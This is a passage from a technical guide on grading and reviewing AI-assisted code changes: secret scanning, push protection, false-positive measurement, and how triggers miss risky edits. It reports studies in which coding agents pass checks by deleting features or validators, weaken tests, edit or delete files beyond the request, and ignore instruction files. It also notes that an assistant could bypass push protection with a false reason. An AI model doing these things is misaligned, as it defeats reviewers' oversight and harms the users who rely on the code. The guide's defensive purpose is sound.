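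Small models do much worse when they have to search whole files by themselves. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports that local models flagged the constant `calendar.MONDAY` as a hard-coded secret. They also often flagged dotenv, a common way to keep secrets out of code.

A reasonable design uses patterns to find candidate secrets and a model only to sort the uncertain ones. A model that runs on the company's own machines is preferable because sending candidates to an outside service discloses any real secrets among them. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are presumably more accurate, but they would still check only candidates that the patterns had found.

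### Leak rates in AI-assisted commits

The best-known figures on AI and leaked secrets come from one vendor, GitGuardian, which counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets, compared with 1.5% of all commits.

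This doesn't show that the assistant caused the difference. People who use Claude Code may more often be starting new projects, which need many keys, or may have less experience handling keys. Their commits may also be larger. The count can include only commits that have a Claude Code label.

According to GitGuardian, public commits grew by 42.7% in 2025, faster than the number of secrets, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The totals therefore don't show a general rise in carelessness. They also depend on the vendor's methods. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes an earlier GitGuardian figure of 23.8 million secrets for 2024, while GitGuardian's new report puts that year at about 21 million. The paper cautions that such figures are not a census, and that detecting a secret doesn't prove that it worked.

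Some independent evidence supports this. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that hard-coded credentials were common in code from ChatGPT and another model, and rare in human-written code. But the study examined code samples, and a developer might have removed the credentials before committing. A comparison of people's and assistants' commits within the same projects would be more convincing.

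AI-assisted commits probably leak secrets more often, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The web shop can apply the same secret triggers to everyone's commits either way.

### Blocking the push

Most faults do harm only after a change merges, so assigning a risk level at the merge gate is early enough to prevent that harm. But a secret can do harm as soon as it reaches a server that other people can read. In a public repository, somebody could copy the payment key before the continuous integration service starts grading the change, and even a correct High grade would then come too late to prevent the leak.

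Code review may miss a secret. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) points out that when one commit adds a secret and a later one removes it, the reviewer sees no difference, but the secret stays in the history. A secret trigger therefore has to scan every commit in a push. A developer whose push fails has to rewrite the commit that contains the secret, because deleting the line in a new commit would still send the old one.

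GitHub's *About push protection* describes two forms of push protection. Push protection for users is on by default but covers only pushes to public repositories. Push protection for repositories can also cover private ones, but it requires GitHub's Secret Protection product and is off until an administrator turns it on. A company therefore shouldn't assume that push protection covers its private code.

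GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations* says that, by default, anyone with write access can bypass the block by giving a reason. GitHub closes the resulting alert if the reason is that the secret is a false positive or used only in tests, but leaves it open if the developer promises to fix it later. A hurried developer therefore has some incentive to choose "used in tests", and an assistant with her permissions may be able to do the same. Delegated bypass, described earlier, requires someone else to approve the exception.

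If the scan takes too long, GitHub also lets the push through and scans the commits afterwards, according to its *Command line push protection*. A team therefore still needs the same trigger at the merge gate.

Blocking is only practical for triggers that are usually right. If every file hash stopped a push, developers would soon bypass the block by habit. The web shop might divide its triggers like this:

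| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Known format with a valid checksum, or a successful live test | Block the push |
| Known format without further proof | Block the push, but let a second person approve an exception |
| Text value next to a word such as "password" | High |
| High entropy alone | No minimum level, only a note for the reviewer |

Even a perfect trigger on code changes misses secrets that enter later. A build tool can copy a key from a server setting into the JavaScript that customers' browsers download, even if no commit ever contained the key. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined ten million websites and found 1,748 credentials. Of those exposed through JavaScript, 62% appeared only in the compiled files. Running the known-format patterns on the build's output as well would catch many of these.

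### Replacing a leaked secret

Once a secret has reached a shared server, deleting the line that contains it doesn't make the secret safe. Git keeps the earlier version, and colleagues' copies of the project and the logs of automated jobs may contain the secret too. Rewriting the Git history removes it from one repository but not from those copies and logs.

The web shop has to make the secret stop working, so it creates a new payment key, switches its servers to it and then revokes the old one. GitHub suggests considering this order, which keeps the checkout running. *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (2023), which collects advice that developers have received, puts immediate revocation first. Revoking first is better when the key was public or somebody is already misusing it, since a short interruption does less harm than fraudulent refunds.

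Many teams apparently never revoke leaked secrets. When GitGuardian retested secrets in January 2026 that had been valid in 2022, over 64% still worked. This is again the vendor's own figure, but checking whether a credential works is simpler than counting leaks.

For some key formats, the code-hosting platform can notify the issuer, which then revokes the key automatically. *Pushed by Accident* (2022) notes that this can't work for SSH keys, which developers use to sign in to servers, because no central company issues them. Somebody has to remove the key from every server that accepts it, so the flag for an SSH key should list those servers or name someone who knows which servers they are.

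If push protection stopped the secret, it never reached the repository on the server. Replacing it may still be sensible when an assistant handled it, because the assistant has probably sent the file's contents to the company that runs the language model.

### Test credentials

The SQL rule for the web shop excludes the test folder, but this is a bad idea for secrets. Most passwords and keys in tests are harmless, but a developer or an assistant may paste a real key into a test to get it to pass. Skipping file types can also miss real secrets. Basak and colleagues found that GitGuardian's scanner skipped HTML files, although these were among the five file types with the most real secrets.

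Making the test values recognisable is safer. The shop could require every invented password to start with `example-only-` and exempt only values that consist of this prefix and a single ordinary word from a fixed list. Exempting every value with the prefix would be too broad, since somebody could put it in front of a real password.

Keys for an issuer's test mode are a borderline case. They usually can't move money, but they may give access to test data, and someone may have copied real customer records into it. Rahman and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when their model classified a `pk_test_` key as harmless, but it was labelled a secret in the benchmark. A minimum rating of Medium, with a question about whether the test data includes real customer records, would be reasonable.

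### Accepted findings and their expiry

A team's first scan of an old repository may return hundreds of findings. The team needs a list of the ones it has accepted, or every later scan will report them again. Real secrets on that list could be forgotten, so the team should assign someone to replace any credential that still works before adding it.

Each entry should identify one value in one file, since an exemption for the whole file would also cover the next secret that somebody adds to it. Line numbers are unreliable because they change whenever someone edits the text above. The entry can hold a hash of the value instead of the value itself, although this protects only long random keys. Anyone can guess `summer2024`, hash it and compare. (A file full of hashes will also set off the entropy trigger, so the list itself needs an exemption from that rule.)

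The entry should also record the reason, the person who accepted it and an expiry date, which should depend on the reason. A dummy key in the documentation could stay on the list for a year. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* accepts a bypass for an already exposed secret that the team plans to replace separately. Such an entry should expire within days, because the secret is usable until it is replaced.

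An expiry date has no effect by itself if the trigger checks only edited lines, because the old secret may be in a file that nobody edits. The web shop therefore needs a scheduled scan of the whole repository, perhaps weekly. The scan should report each finding whose acceptance has expired to the person who accepted it, or to their team if that person has left.

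## Measuring and reducing false positives

The web shop now has triggers for paths, SQL and secrets, but nobody knows how often they are wrong on real changes. If the shop enforces the whole list at once and it flags a large share of changes, the code owners may well be approving changes unread within a week. It is safer to run the list on past changes, label a sample of them, run it in silent mode on new changes, and then enforce one trigger at a time.

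### Testing on past changes

The first test needs only a script that runs the current triggers on every change merged in the past three months and counts how many changes each trigger would have flagged per week. If a trigger would have fired forty times a week, the team should probably fix it before anyone spends time judging individual flags.

Google tests its compiler checks in a similar way. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, its teams run a new check over the whole codebase, refine it and fix every existing case before the check can stop a build. Risk triggers apply to edits rather than finished code, so it is better to test them on past changes.

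The script should grade both the first submitted version of each change and the merged version. If an assistant added a `DELETE` without a condition and a reviewer had it removed, the trigger would find nothing in the merged version.

Next, people have to label which changes needed the extra review. The team should first write down the question the labellers will answer, for example "Would the payments team have wanted to read this before it merged?" This differs from asking whether the change had a fault, because the refund fix needed a specialist's review even if all three lines were right. The labellers shouldn't see the grades, and two of them should label some of the same changes. If they often disagree, the question is too vague for the results to mean much.

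At 400 changes a week, three months of history holds about 5,200 changes, far too many to label. A reasonable start would be to label 30 flagged changes per trigger and 200 unflagged ones. With five triggers, that makes 350 changes, or about 29 hours of work at five minutes each.

*Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, by Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, describes how Amazon judges the rules of its automatic code checker. They consider precision and recall infeasible to measure on industrial code because nobody knows the right answers. Companies more often use the fix rate, the share of warnings that lead to a correction within the same review. But this favours rules whose warnings are easy to act on. For example, developers usually remove a hard-coded password at once, but they may be unable to replace a weak encryption method until other software can change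 too.

A risk grade doesn't even have a fix rate because, as at Ona, an approval without comments doesn't show whether anybody read the change.

Feedback buttons take little effort to add, but few people use them. Developers gave feedback on about 14% of the roughly 10,000 recommendations in Amazon's experiment. For Tricorder, Google's code-checking platform, Luo and colleagues cite 764 reactions to 93,000 recommendations a day, which is under 1%. The people who respond may not be typical, so a small labelled sample is probably worth the 29 hours.

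Past incidents are also useful test cases, unless somebody used them to write the list. A pattern written after the last refund fault will catch that fault. The team should hold back some incidents for testing when it writes the list, or test the list on later incidents.

### Silent mode, then one trigger at a time

Silent mode tests two things that history can't show, without delaying anyone: whether grading finishes before developers want to merge, and whether the script runs again after every push.

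When a GitHub ruleset has the status "Evaluate", GitHub blocks nothing but records which actions would have broken the rules. GitHub's *Managing policies for code governance* explains that companies can also fetch these records with a program. For a required reviewer rule, the records presumably show a failure only if the named team hadn't approved the change. A change to the billing folder that the payments team had already approved would count as a pass, so the number of failures would understate how often the path matched. A team that wants to measure its triggers should therefore keep its own log of every grade and the triggers that caused it.

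Nobody complains about false positives in silent mode, so someone has to read the log every week to find them. Four weeks in silent mode is probably enough for triggers that fire daily. A trigger on the tenant boundary might not fire at all in that time, so the team would have to rely on its results on past changes.

The shop could then start by enforcing the billing trigger, which rarely fires and guards against the costliest faults, and add another trigger every week or two. If merging suddenly slows down, the team will know which trigger to look at. Google has also introduced some of its analyzers gradually, offering them first as optional checks for individual projects, improving them with feedback, and making them the default once they had enough users.

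Google counts a warning as an effective false positive if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning was correct. It allows up to 10% of warnings shown during code review to be effective false positives, but allows none from a check that stops the build. A path list can't meet either standard, as the following example shows.

### A week of 400 changes

Suppose the web shop's developers and assistants submit 400 changes in a week, and 8 of them need a specialist's review. The list grades 66 changes High or Critical, including 7 of those 8. (To keep the sums simple, each flagged change sets off only one trigger.)

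| Trigger | Flagged | Needed the extra review | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency files | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Authentication folder | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Billing folder | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Destructive SQL | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Embedded secrets | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **66** | **7** | **59** |

recall = 7 / 8 = 87.5%

precision = 7 / 66 = 10.6%

One trigger causes 40 of the 59 false positives. If the shop removes it, the list still catches the same 7 changes but flags only 26, and precision rises to 7/26, or 26.9%. Assuming half an hour per review, this is the effect on the code owners' time:

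| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes flagged | 66 | 26 |
| Precision | 10.6% | 26.9% |
| Recall | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Review hours | 33 | 13 |
| Hours per change that needed the review | 4.7 | 1.9 |

*A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco in which reviewers found far fewer defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. At that rate, half an hour is enough for about 250 lines. If reviewers could dismiss each false positive in ten minutes, total review time would fall from about 13 hours to 7, so the saving depends heavily on how long a harmless change takes to read.

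Precision of 26.9% still looks poor. *Quieting the Static* (2023) cites estimates that 18% to 86% of warnings from static analysis tools, which check code without running it, are false positives. The shop's original list, at 89%, is above that range, and the shorter one, at 73%, is towards the top of it. Google's 10% limit would allow less than one false positive alongside the seven correct flags.

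Most of the changes the shorter list flags don't need a specialist, mainly because so few changes do. The list flags only 19 of the 392 changes that don't need one, or about 5%, but those 19 easily outnumber the 7 that do. Most of Google's checks also make a more specific claim, since they report a fault in a particular line, while a trigger only marks a change for somebody to look at.

If an hour of a code owner's time costs $100, the shop pays about $470 for each useful review before removing the trigger and about $190 afterwards. Either price is reasonable for code that could pay out thousands of dollars in mistaken refunds, but too high for code whose worst fault is a confusing menu.

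*Static Analysis Deployment Pitfalls* (2022) argues that static analysis can be efficient even with a very high false-positive rate, because a warning takes the developer directly to the fault and a wrong one is quick to reject. This applies well to a content trigger that points at a single SQL statement, but less well to a path trigger, since a reviewer often has to read the whole change to see that it is harmless.

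One week of data is also too little to judge the list. With only 8 changes that needed the extra review, a 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 53% to 98%. The team should calculate the figures weekly but base decisions on several weeks of combined data, unless a trigger is causing obvious trouble.

### Checking for misses

Because the example is invented, we know that eight changes needed the extra review. A real team would know about only the seven that the list caught, since its weekly figures would not include the eighth. A team that measures only false positives can also get a perfect score by flagging nothing. The 334 unflagged changes therefore need a separate check.

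Suppose somebody reads a random sample of 100 of them and finds no misses. If a share *m* of all unflagged changes were misses, the chance of a clean sample would be roughly:

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰

At a miss rate of 3%, the chance of a clean sample of 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A clean sample therefore makes a rate much above 3% unlikely, but 3% of the 334 unflagged changes is still about ten misses. (The exact limit is nearer eight, because the sample covers almost a third of the unflagged changes.) With seven correct flags and ten misses, recall would be only 41%, even though the check found no misses.

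In the example there is just one miss, and a sample of 100 has only a 30% chance of including it.

A sample of *n* changes with no misses rules out miss rates above roughly 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 changes with no misses, which the shop could collect by reading 25 a week for twelve weeks, at about two hours a week. The limit applies to the average miss rate over those twelve weeks, so the shop would have to start again after a major revision of the list.

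The shop could also read more of the unflagged changes that seem likely to matter, such as those to files that import billing code. This finds more misses per hour, but to estimate the overall rate, the team must weight these changes and the other unflagged changes by the real size of each group. Tracing every incident back to the grade its change received takes even less work, but it finds only the faults that somebody has noticed.

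Mirage Security, whose list of six file groups appeared earlier, does a weekly review of every change approved by AI instead of a sample. That removes the sampling error, and it's probably the better choice while AI approves only a few changes. But the review comes after the approval, so a faulty refund calculation could be live for days before anyone reads it. The work also grows with the number of approvals. Reading all 334 unflagged changes at the web shop would take nearly 28 hours at five minutes each, more than the 20 hours saved by removing the dependency trigger. Even a complete review can overlook misses if the reader's attention fades partway through.

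### Whether too many warnings dull attention

False positives certainly waste time. They plausibly also make people careless about correct warnings, but the evidence for this is less direct. Luo and colleagues cite a report from Coverity, a maker of static analysis tools, that is based on the company's experience rather than an experiment. It suggests that developers start ignoring a tool when they perceive more than 30% of its warnings as false.

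In the Anthropic trial described earlier, only 13.6% of 1,053 testers stopped a planted dangerous command, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had recruited the testers for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Approving the planted command never ran anything dangerous.

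Anthropic's automatic classifier let 116 of the same commands through, and people stopped only 6 of those, so review by tired people added very little to the automatic check.

The trial fits the idea of warning fatigue, but there are reasons for caution. Anthropic published it to justify making the classifier the default, and doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. If so, part of the decline reflects who was still being tested rather than the effect of the prompts. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects.

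Approving commands is also a different task from reviewing code. Permission prompts can interrupt someone dozens of times an hour while they are trying to finish something else. A code owner opens a change to read it, usually sees far fewer in a day, and puts her name to the approval. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code's users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that the type of request matters. Plans may simply contain more to object to, so the gap isn't a direct measure of attention, but it is a reason not to apply the 13.6% to code review.

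Even if the figures did carry over, fewer warnings wouldn't be enough, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts. A short list of triggers gives reviewers time to read carefully, but they may still not do so.

Studies of code review are more directly relevant, but they examine growing exposure to AI-written changes rather than false warnings. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes by AI agents in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

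Reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have written better code. The study didn't measure code quality directly, so it can't rule out the second explanation. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, which counts against reviewers simply becoming lenient about everything. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because reviewers naturally have less to say about changes they approve.

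*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no significant decline in how varied, specific or constructive the comments were. The average comment was about 17.5 words long at both the start and the end. Reviewers apparently commented less often, but the comments they did write were no worse, so a team probably can't detect fatigue by checking whether comments have become vague.

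*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of changes per reviewer at one software company roughly doubled as AI use spread, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. This is mildly reassuring, although reverts reflect only the faults that somebody noticed.

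Together, these studies make it likely that people review less thoroughly as the volume grows, but they don't show how much of the decline a shorter trigger list would reverse. The web shop can justify removing the dependency trigger by the 20 hours alone, even if reviewers don't become more attentive.

### Remedies and their costs

Some false positives come from simple mistakes in how a trigger runs or how its message is worded. Google once found that its C++ checker was also running on files in another language, where its results were useless. Developers complained almost every week about another Google check because they thought it had miscounted. The check was right, and the complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to explain the actual problem. The shop should look for such mistakes first, because fixing them doesn't reduce coverage.

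The other remedies all give something up:

| Remedy | Example at the web shop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the path | Leave translated error messages out of the authentication trigger | Nobody gets a flag if sensitive code later moves into that folder |
| Add a content condition | Grade a dependency file High only if the change adds a package | The trigger misses a change if either condition fails |
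| Make an exception that expires | Skip one renaming project in the billing folder for two weeks | A fault in the exempted work goes unflagged |
| Log overrides | Let a code owner lower a grade by giving a reason | Somebody has to read the log |
| Retire the trigger | Stop flagging a word that has never led to a useful review | The next match might have mattered |

**Combining a path with a content condition** usually removes more false positives than narrowing the path, but it can also lose more correct flags. If the path matches 95% of the relevant changes, the content condition matches 90%, and their misses are unrelated, the pair matches about 86%. To lose fewer correct flags, the shop can rate every path match at least Medium and raise it to High when the content condition also matches, as suggested earlier for dependency files.

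**Exceptions** need an end date, just as accepted secrets do. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) distinguishes a bypass, which leaves prominent audit records, from an exemption, which skips the rule silently. GitHub suggests exemptions for trusted automation that submits many changes. Exempting the shop's automatic package updates would reduce friction, but the shop would lose the records it needs to check whether the exception was safe. It should at least keep grading those changes in its own log.

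Exceptions should apply to a project rather than to one person. Google used to let individual developers hide results from particular checks. When it removed the option, developers complained immediately, and Google investigated and found bugs and false positives that the personal settings had hidden. It turned off one HTML checker for everyone because the checker was so rarely helpful.

Overrides are an easy source of evidence about false positives, provided that people give honest reasons for them. GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard generally available* (2026) describes charts of failures and bypasses over time, a list of the people who bypass rules most often, and an option to export the data. The list is easy to misread, because the payments team's most active developer may be at the top simply because she makes the most changes to the billing folder.

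An override also doesn't prove that the trigger was wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers suppressed warnings because of false positives, but also because of unclear messages, badly configured tools and code from other companies. The shop could offer a short menu of reasons, such as "harmless edit", "unclear message" and "urgent fix". Only "harmless edit" suggests changing the pattern. Overrides marked "urgent fix" should get a proper review the next day.

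**Letting authors clear a flag** can save the reviewer's time without weakening the trigger. Tealium, a software company whose process Buenahora describes, labels changes that exceed 1,000 lines, touch a file without tests or alter a database's structure. The author can clear a label by splitting the change, adding the tests or explaining the database change. This works when the author can fix the flagged problem, but it wouldn't work for the refund calculation, which remains dangerous however well the author explains it.

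**Retiring a trigger** is the hardest decision to get right, because a run of empty flags doesn't prove that the trigger is useless. The dependency trigger fired 40 times in the example week without a useful result. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about one in 13 of its flags could still be useful. After twelve such weeks, or 480 empty flags, that limit would fall to about one in 160, and the shop could lower the trigger to Medium with more confidence.

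The opposite case is a trigger on the tenant boundary that fires four times a year and has never found a fault. The shop should keep it, because it takes only two hours a year and a single leak between merchants could do far more harm than that lost time. A trigger should be judged by the time it takes for each useful flag, weighed against the harm it guards against.

A content trigger may also stop finding problems because developers have learned from it. Luo and colleagues count how often developers write code that a rule covers without breaking the rule, since people can learn from earlier warnings. If the shop's developers have started adding a condition to every `DELETE`, the SQL trigger will stop firing, but they could start omitting the condition again if the trigger is removed. Keeping a trigger that rarely fires takes almost no effort. For noisy triggers, the shop could follow Google,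 which disables an analyzer when "Not useful" clicks pass 10% of the number of "Please fix" clicks and restores it once its authors have improved it. The shop could return a noisy trigger to silent mode, where it would still log what it would have caught.

After any of these repairs, the team should run the revised list on its labelled changes again. If the list no longer flags a change that needed the extra review, someone has to decide whether the hours saved justify missing it. To report the new precision, the team needs a few weeks of fresh changes, because it has just adjusted the list to suit the labelled ones.

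## Changes that escape the list, by accident or by design

Some dangerous changes will get past even a well-tested list. Usually this happens by accident, because the risky code is in a file nobody listed or its wording matches no pattern. Sometimes an assistant satisfies a check without meeting its purpose, such as by deleting the feature that broke a rule. Occasionally someone intends harm, either a person with access to the code or an outsider who plants an instruction where an assistant will read it.

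Nobody seems to have counted how often each of these gets past a trigger list. Ordinary misses are almost certainly the most common, since they require neither a badly designed check nor an attacker. In some experiments, assistants often defeat the purpose of a check, but a count from real projects suggests they rarely do so in everyday work. Deliberate harm is probably the rarest, though one successful case could cost the web shop more money than a year of ordinary faults.

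### Ordinary misses

Path and keyword triggers can miss a risky edit because they don't check how it changes the program's behavior. Suppose an assistant tidies a shared function that looks up a customer's account, and the function now returns an empty result where it used to stop with an error. The file isn't on the list and the edit contains no listed word, so no trigger fires. But the refund page, which isn't in the diff, treats an empty result as a customer with no refund limit, so the fault can't be seen from the diff alone.

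Edits that matter for security can be almost anywhere. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a study of agents' changes on GitHub, found that their security work included refactoring, error handling, input validation and dependency updates as well as fixes for specific vulnerabilities. Much of that code is probably outside any authentication folder. (Framework migrations that delete data without any SQL are another example of wording that a pattern misses.)

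Changes also contain behaviour that nobody asked for. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's command-line agent with 18 models. They undid each block of edited lines separately and reran the task's tests to see whether the block was needed. On a benchmark of Python tasks, on average 11% of the code blocks in a change were unneeded. Of those, 89% altered what the program did, for example by suppressing an error on inputs similar to those in the task.

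Developers also include unneeded code in their fixes, so OWASP's warning about edits outside the task is worth heeding for people's changes too. By the same measure, developers' fixes contained slightly more unneeded code than the agents' fixes, although the agents' contained more under a second measure that used the developers' fixes as a reference. Most of the agents' extra edits on that benchmark were new or altered tests, which a reviewer may welcome.

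Several harmless-looking changes can also together cause a fault. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), agents made three successive changes to the same code, and the code stayed fully working throughout in at most 24% of these sequences. The agents couldn't see the tests from earlier tasks, so they had no way to notice when they broke something. Failures in those earlier tests predicted which changes would cause trouble later, but the structure of the code didn't.

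Grading related changes together only partly solves this problem. Under the maximum rule, a combined change gets the highest level that any of its parts received, because each pattern still matches the same files and lines. Three Low changes therefore usually make another Low change. Combining them can raise the level above that only when a rule depends on the whole change, such as a size limit or a trigger that needs both a path and a keyword.

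The larger benefit is that the reviewer can see the full effect at once. The web shop could link all changes from the same task, show their combined diff next to the latest one, and keep running the tests from earlier tasks.

### Satisfying a check without meeting its purpose

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 small changes to ten open-source projects. In one kind of violation, a data module imported code from a web page, which the project's rules forbade. Claude Code then worked on each change five times with each of three models. In one version of the experiment, Wynter asked it to review the change, fix any problems and keep the result minimal. In another, Wynter gave it a commercial checker's list of violations, with the location of each and the goal of its repair.

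The agents often got rid of a violation by deleting a file that the change had added, which also removed the feature. The table shows how many of the 125 runs per model this happened in. The checker could also report deleted files to the agent, and Wynter ran it both with and without this option.

| Model | No checker | Checker, deletion reports off | Checker, deletion reports on |
|---|---|---|---|
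| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Fable, the largest model, deleted features most often when it worked without the checker. It would have succeeded in 80% of those runs if Wynter had counted only whether the violations were gone, but it repaired the code in only 45%.

Reporting deleted files nearly solved the problem it addressed. But in 21 Python repairs across all versions of the experiment, the agent kept the file and removed the new behaviour from it. In one case it deleted a validator, the code that rejects bad data. This satisfied the import rule and left the file in place, but nothing checked the data any more. A content trigger that scans only added lines would also miss such a change.

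Assistants may delete features this way less often in ordinary work. The agents had no compiler and couldn't run tests, so nothing failed when a feature disappeared. The faulty code was usually in a new file, which made deletion the easiest fix, and the instruction to "fix any problems" arguably permits it. At the web shop, the developer who had asked for the feature would presumably notice that it was missing. Wynter's company sells the checker, so an independent replication would be valuable.

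Counts of removed tests are much lower. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow code in real projects. Of the 472 fixes that changed a test file, only 3 removed tests, and most added new ones. These are performance fixes, though, and an agent may be more likely to remove a test that blocks its change.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a series of small tasks and screened 504 steps of their work for weakened tests. In 45 of the steps, the agents had removed lines that check a result. But the code never passed an agent's version of the tests while failing the original tests, so the removals don't seem to have hidden a fault.

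To catch removals, the web shop should scan removed lines for permission checks, validation and tests, and compare how many tests ran before and after the change. GitHub advises reviewers to stop any change that weakens the automatic checks until somebody has justified it. Its examples are a lower threshold for test coverage, a renamed or skipped test, and a step that now runs only under certain conditions. These are easy to turn into triggers because most are in a few configuration files.

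A reviewer can't tell from a count of tests whether a new feature still works. For a High or Critical change, the reviewer should therefore try what the developer asked for, or at least find a test that fails without the change.

### Edits outside the request

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents narrow tasks, such as moving a function to another file, and checked what else they changed. On the file-management tasks, agents modified unrelated files in 0% to 21.5% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. The models date from 2025, so current rates may well be lower. The wide range matters more for the web shop, because a team can learn little about one assistant from experience with another.

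*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless requests that an agent could complete within its permitted scope. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some temporary files and an old settings file, which holds the only copy of the live database's address and an access key. A careful agent would delete the temporary files and ask about the rest, but Claude Code deleted everything.

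Each scenario came in two versions, which differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code went out of scope in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Removing the statement also raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model the researchers could compare across agents.

How often an agent went out of scope also depended on its software. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Qu and colleagues turned off the agents' permission checks for these tests, so the rates measure what the agents tried to do rather than what a careful team would let them do.

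A merge gate can't catch some of this harm. Projects usually tell Git to ignore settings files that contain passwords, so if an assistant deletes one, the deletion won't appear in the change it later proposes. As with the Replit database, the remedy is to restrict what the assistant can delete and to keep a copy elsewhere.

### Rules in a prompt and rules outside the model

A team can write "do not edit the billing folder without approval" in an instruction file, or it can block the merge until someone approves. The instruction takes a minute to write and influences the assistant before it starts work, but the assistant may not follow it.

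Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often agents follow written instructions in real projects. They extracted instructions from files such as `AGENTS.md`, generated scripts to test whether a commit followed each one, and ran the scripts on 6,541 commits by agents. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they never followed.

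Part of that split comes from small samples. The median instruction applied to three commits, and about a quarter applied to only one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. The scripts also can't test instructions that leave no trace in the code, such as running a particular tool before committing. The overall result is therefore a poor guide to any single safety rule, especially as most of the instructions concerned implementation details, testing or documentation.

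Compliance rates vary widely in other evaluations. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which agents complied with individual policies 80% to 86% of the time. It also cites a test of projects' rules on AI contributions, in which none of the four models ever obeyed a rule that required it to refuse to contribute. Putting the exact text of the rule in the prompt didn't help. A rule that requires an assistant to stop work conflicts with the task it has just received, and a team would write this kind of rule for its most sensitive code.

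An assistant can fail to follow even a clear instruction. *ContextCov* (2026) gives two common reasons: the surrounding code contradicts the rule, or the assistant is handling so much text that the rule loses influence. It proposes turning instruction files into automatic checks, which suits rules such as "the user interface must not import from the database layer". A person has to decide what a vague rule means before it can become a check.

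Do and colleagues compared written rules with restricted tools. They averaged eleven kinds of misbehaviour, including failures to read relevant files or to finish the task:

| Agent | No added rules | Written rules | Rules and task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 12.8% | 13.0% | 6.1% |
| OpenHands | 18.2% | 17.0% | 12.3% |

Written rules barely changed the average, but adding tools that could make only narrow edits cut it considerably. In OpenHands, however, most of the drop in runs that modified unrelated files came with the rules alone, from 15.2% to 10.7%, and adding the tools lowered the share only to 10.1%. OpenHands could still use its ordinary editor and shell commands, so the narrow tools didn't prevent wider edits.

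This seems to conflict with the drop from 17.1% to 0.0% that Qu and colleagues found when the prompt stated the permitted scope. The most likely explanation is that Qu and colleagues specified what was allowed in that task, while Do and colleagues gave general advice about inspecting files and staying careful. If so, a developer at the web shop should name the files or functions an assistant may change for each task, instead of relying on a general warning in the instruction file.

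Dhuri tested a rules file alongside an enforced gate. Three agents worked on tasks that tempted them to cross a boundary, for example by using a forbidden route to finish a job. With the gate in place, they tried to cross in 5 of 90 runs (3 without the rules file and 2 with it), and the gate blocked every attempt. In another 60 runs, with no gate and a file containing no relevant rules, agents crossed the boundary in 4.

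These numbers are too small to compare, and a mistake in Dhuri's script means nobody knows how the rules file alone would have performed at most of the boundaries. Still, the rules file's effect depended on how an agent interpreted its wording, while the gate's result did not. One line in the file required certain requests to carry a unique key, so that repeating a request would have no further effect. Codex CLI applied the line to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents read the same file and lost less than 2.5 points.

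The gate worked because Dhuri could list every forbidden request in advance. It would have let through any harmful request not on the list, and a merge gate that relies on triggers has the same weakness. The web shop should enforce the boundaries it can list and use written instructions for the rest.

### Deliberate harm

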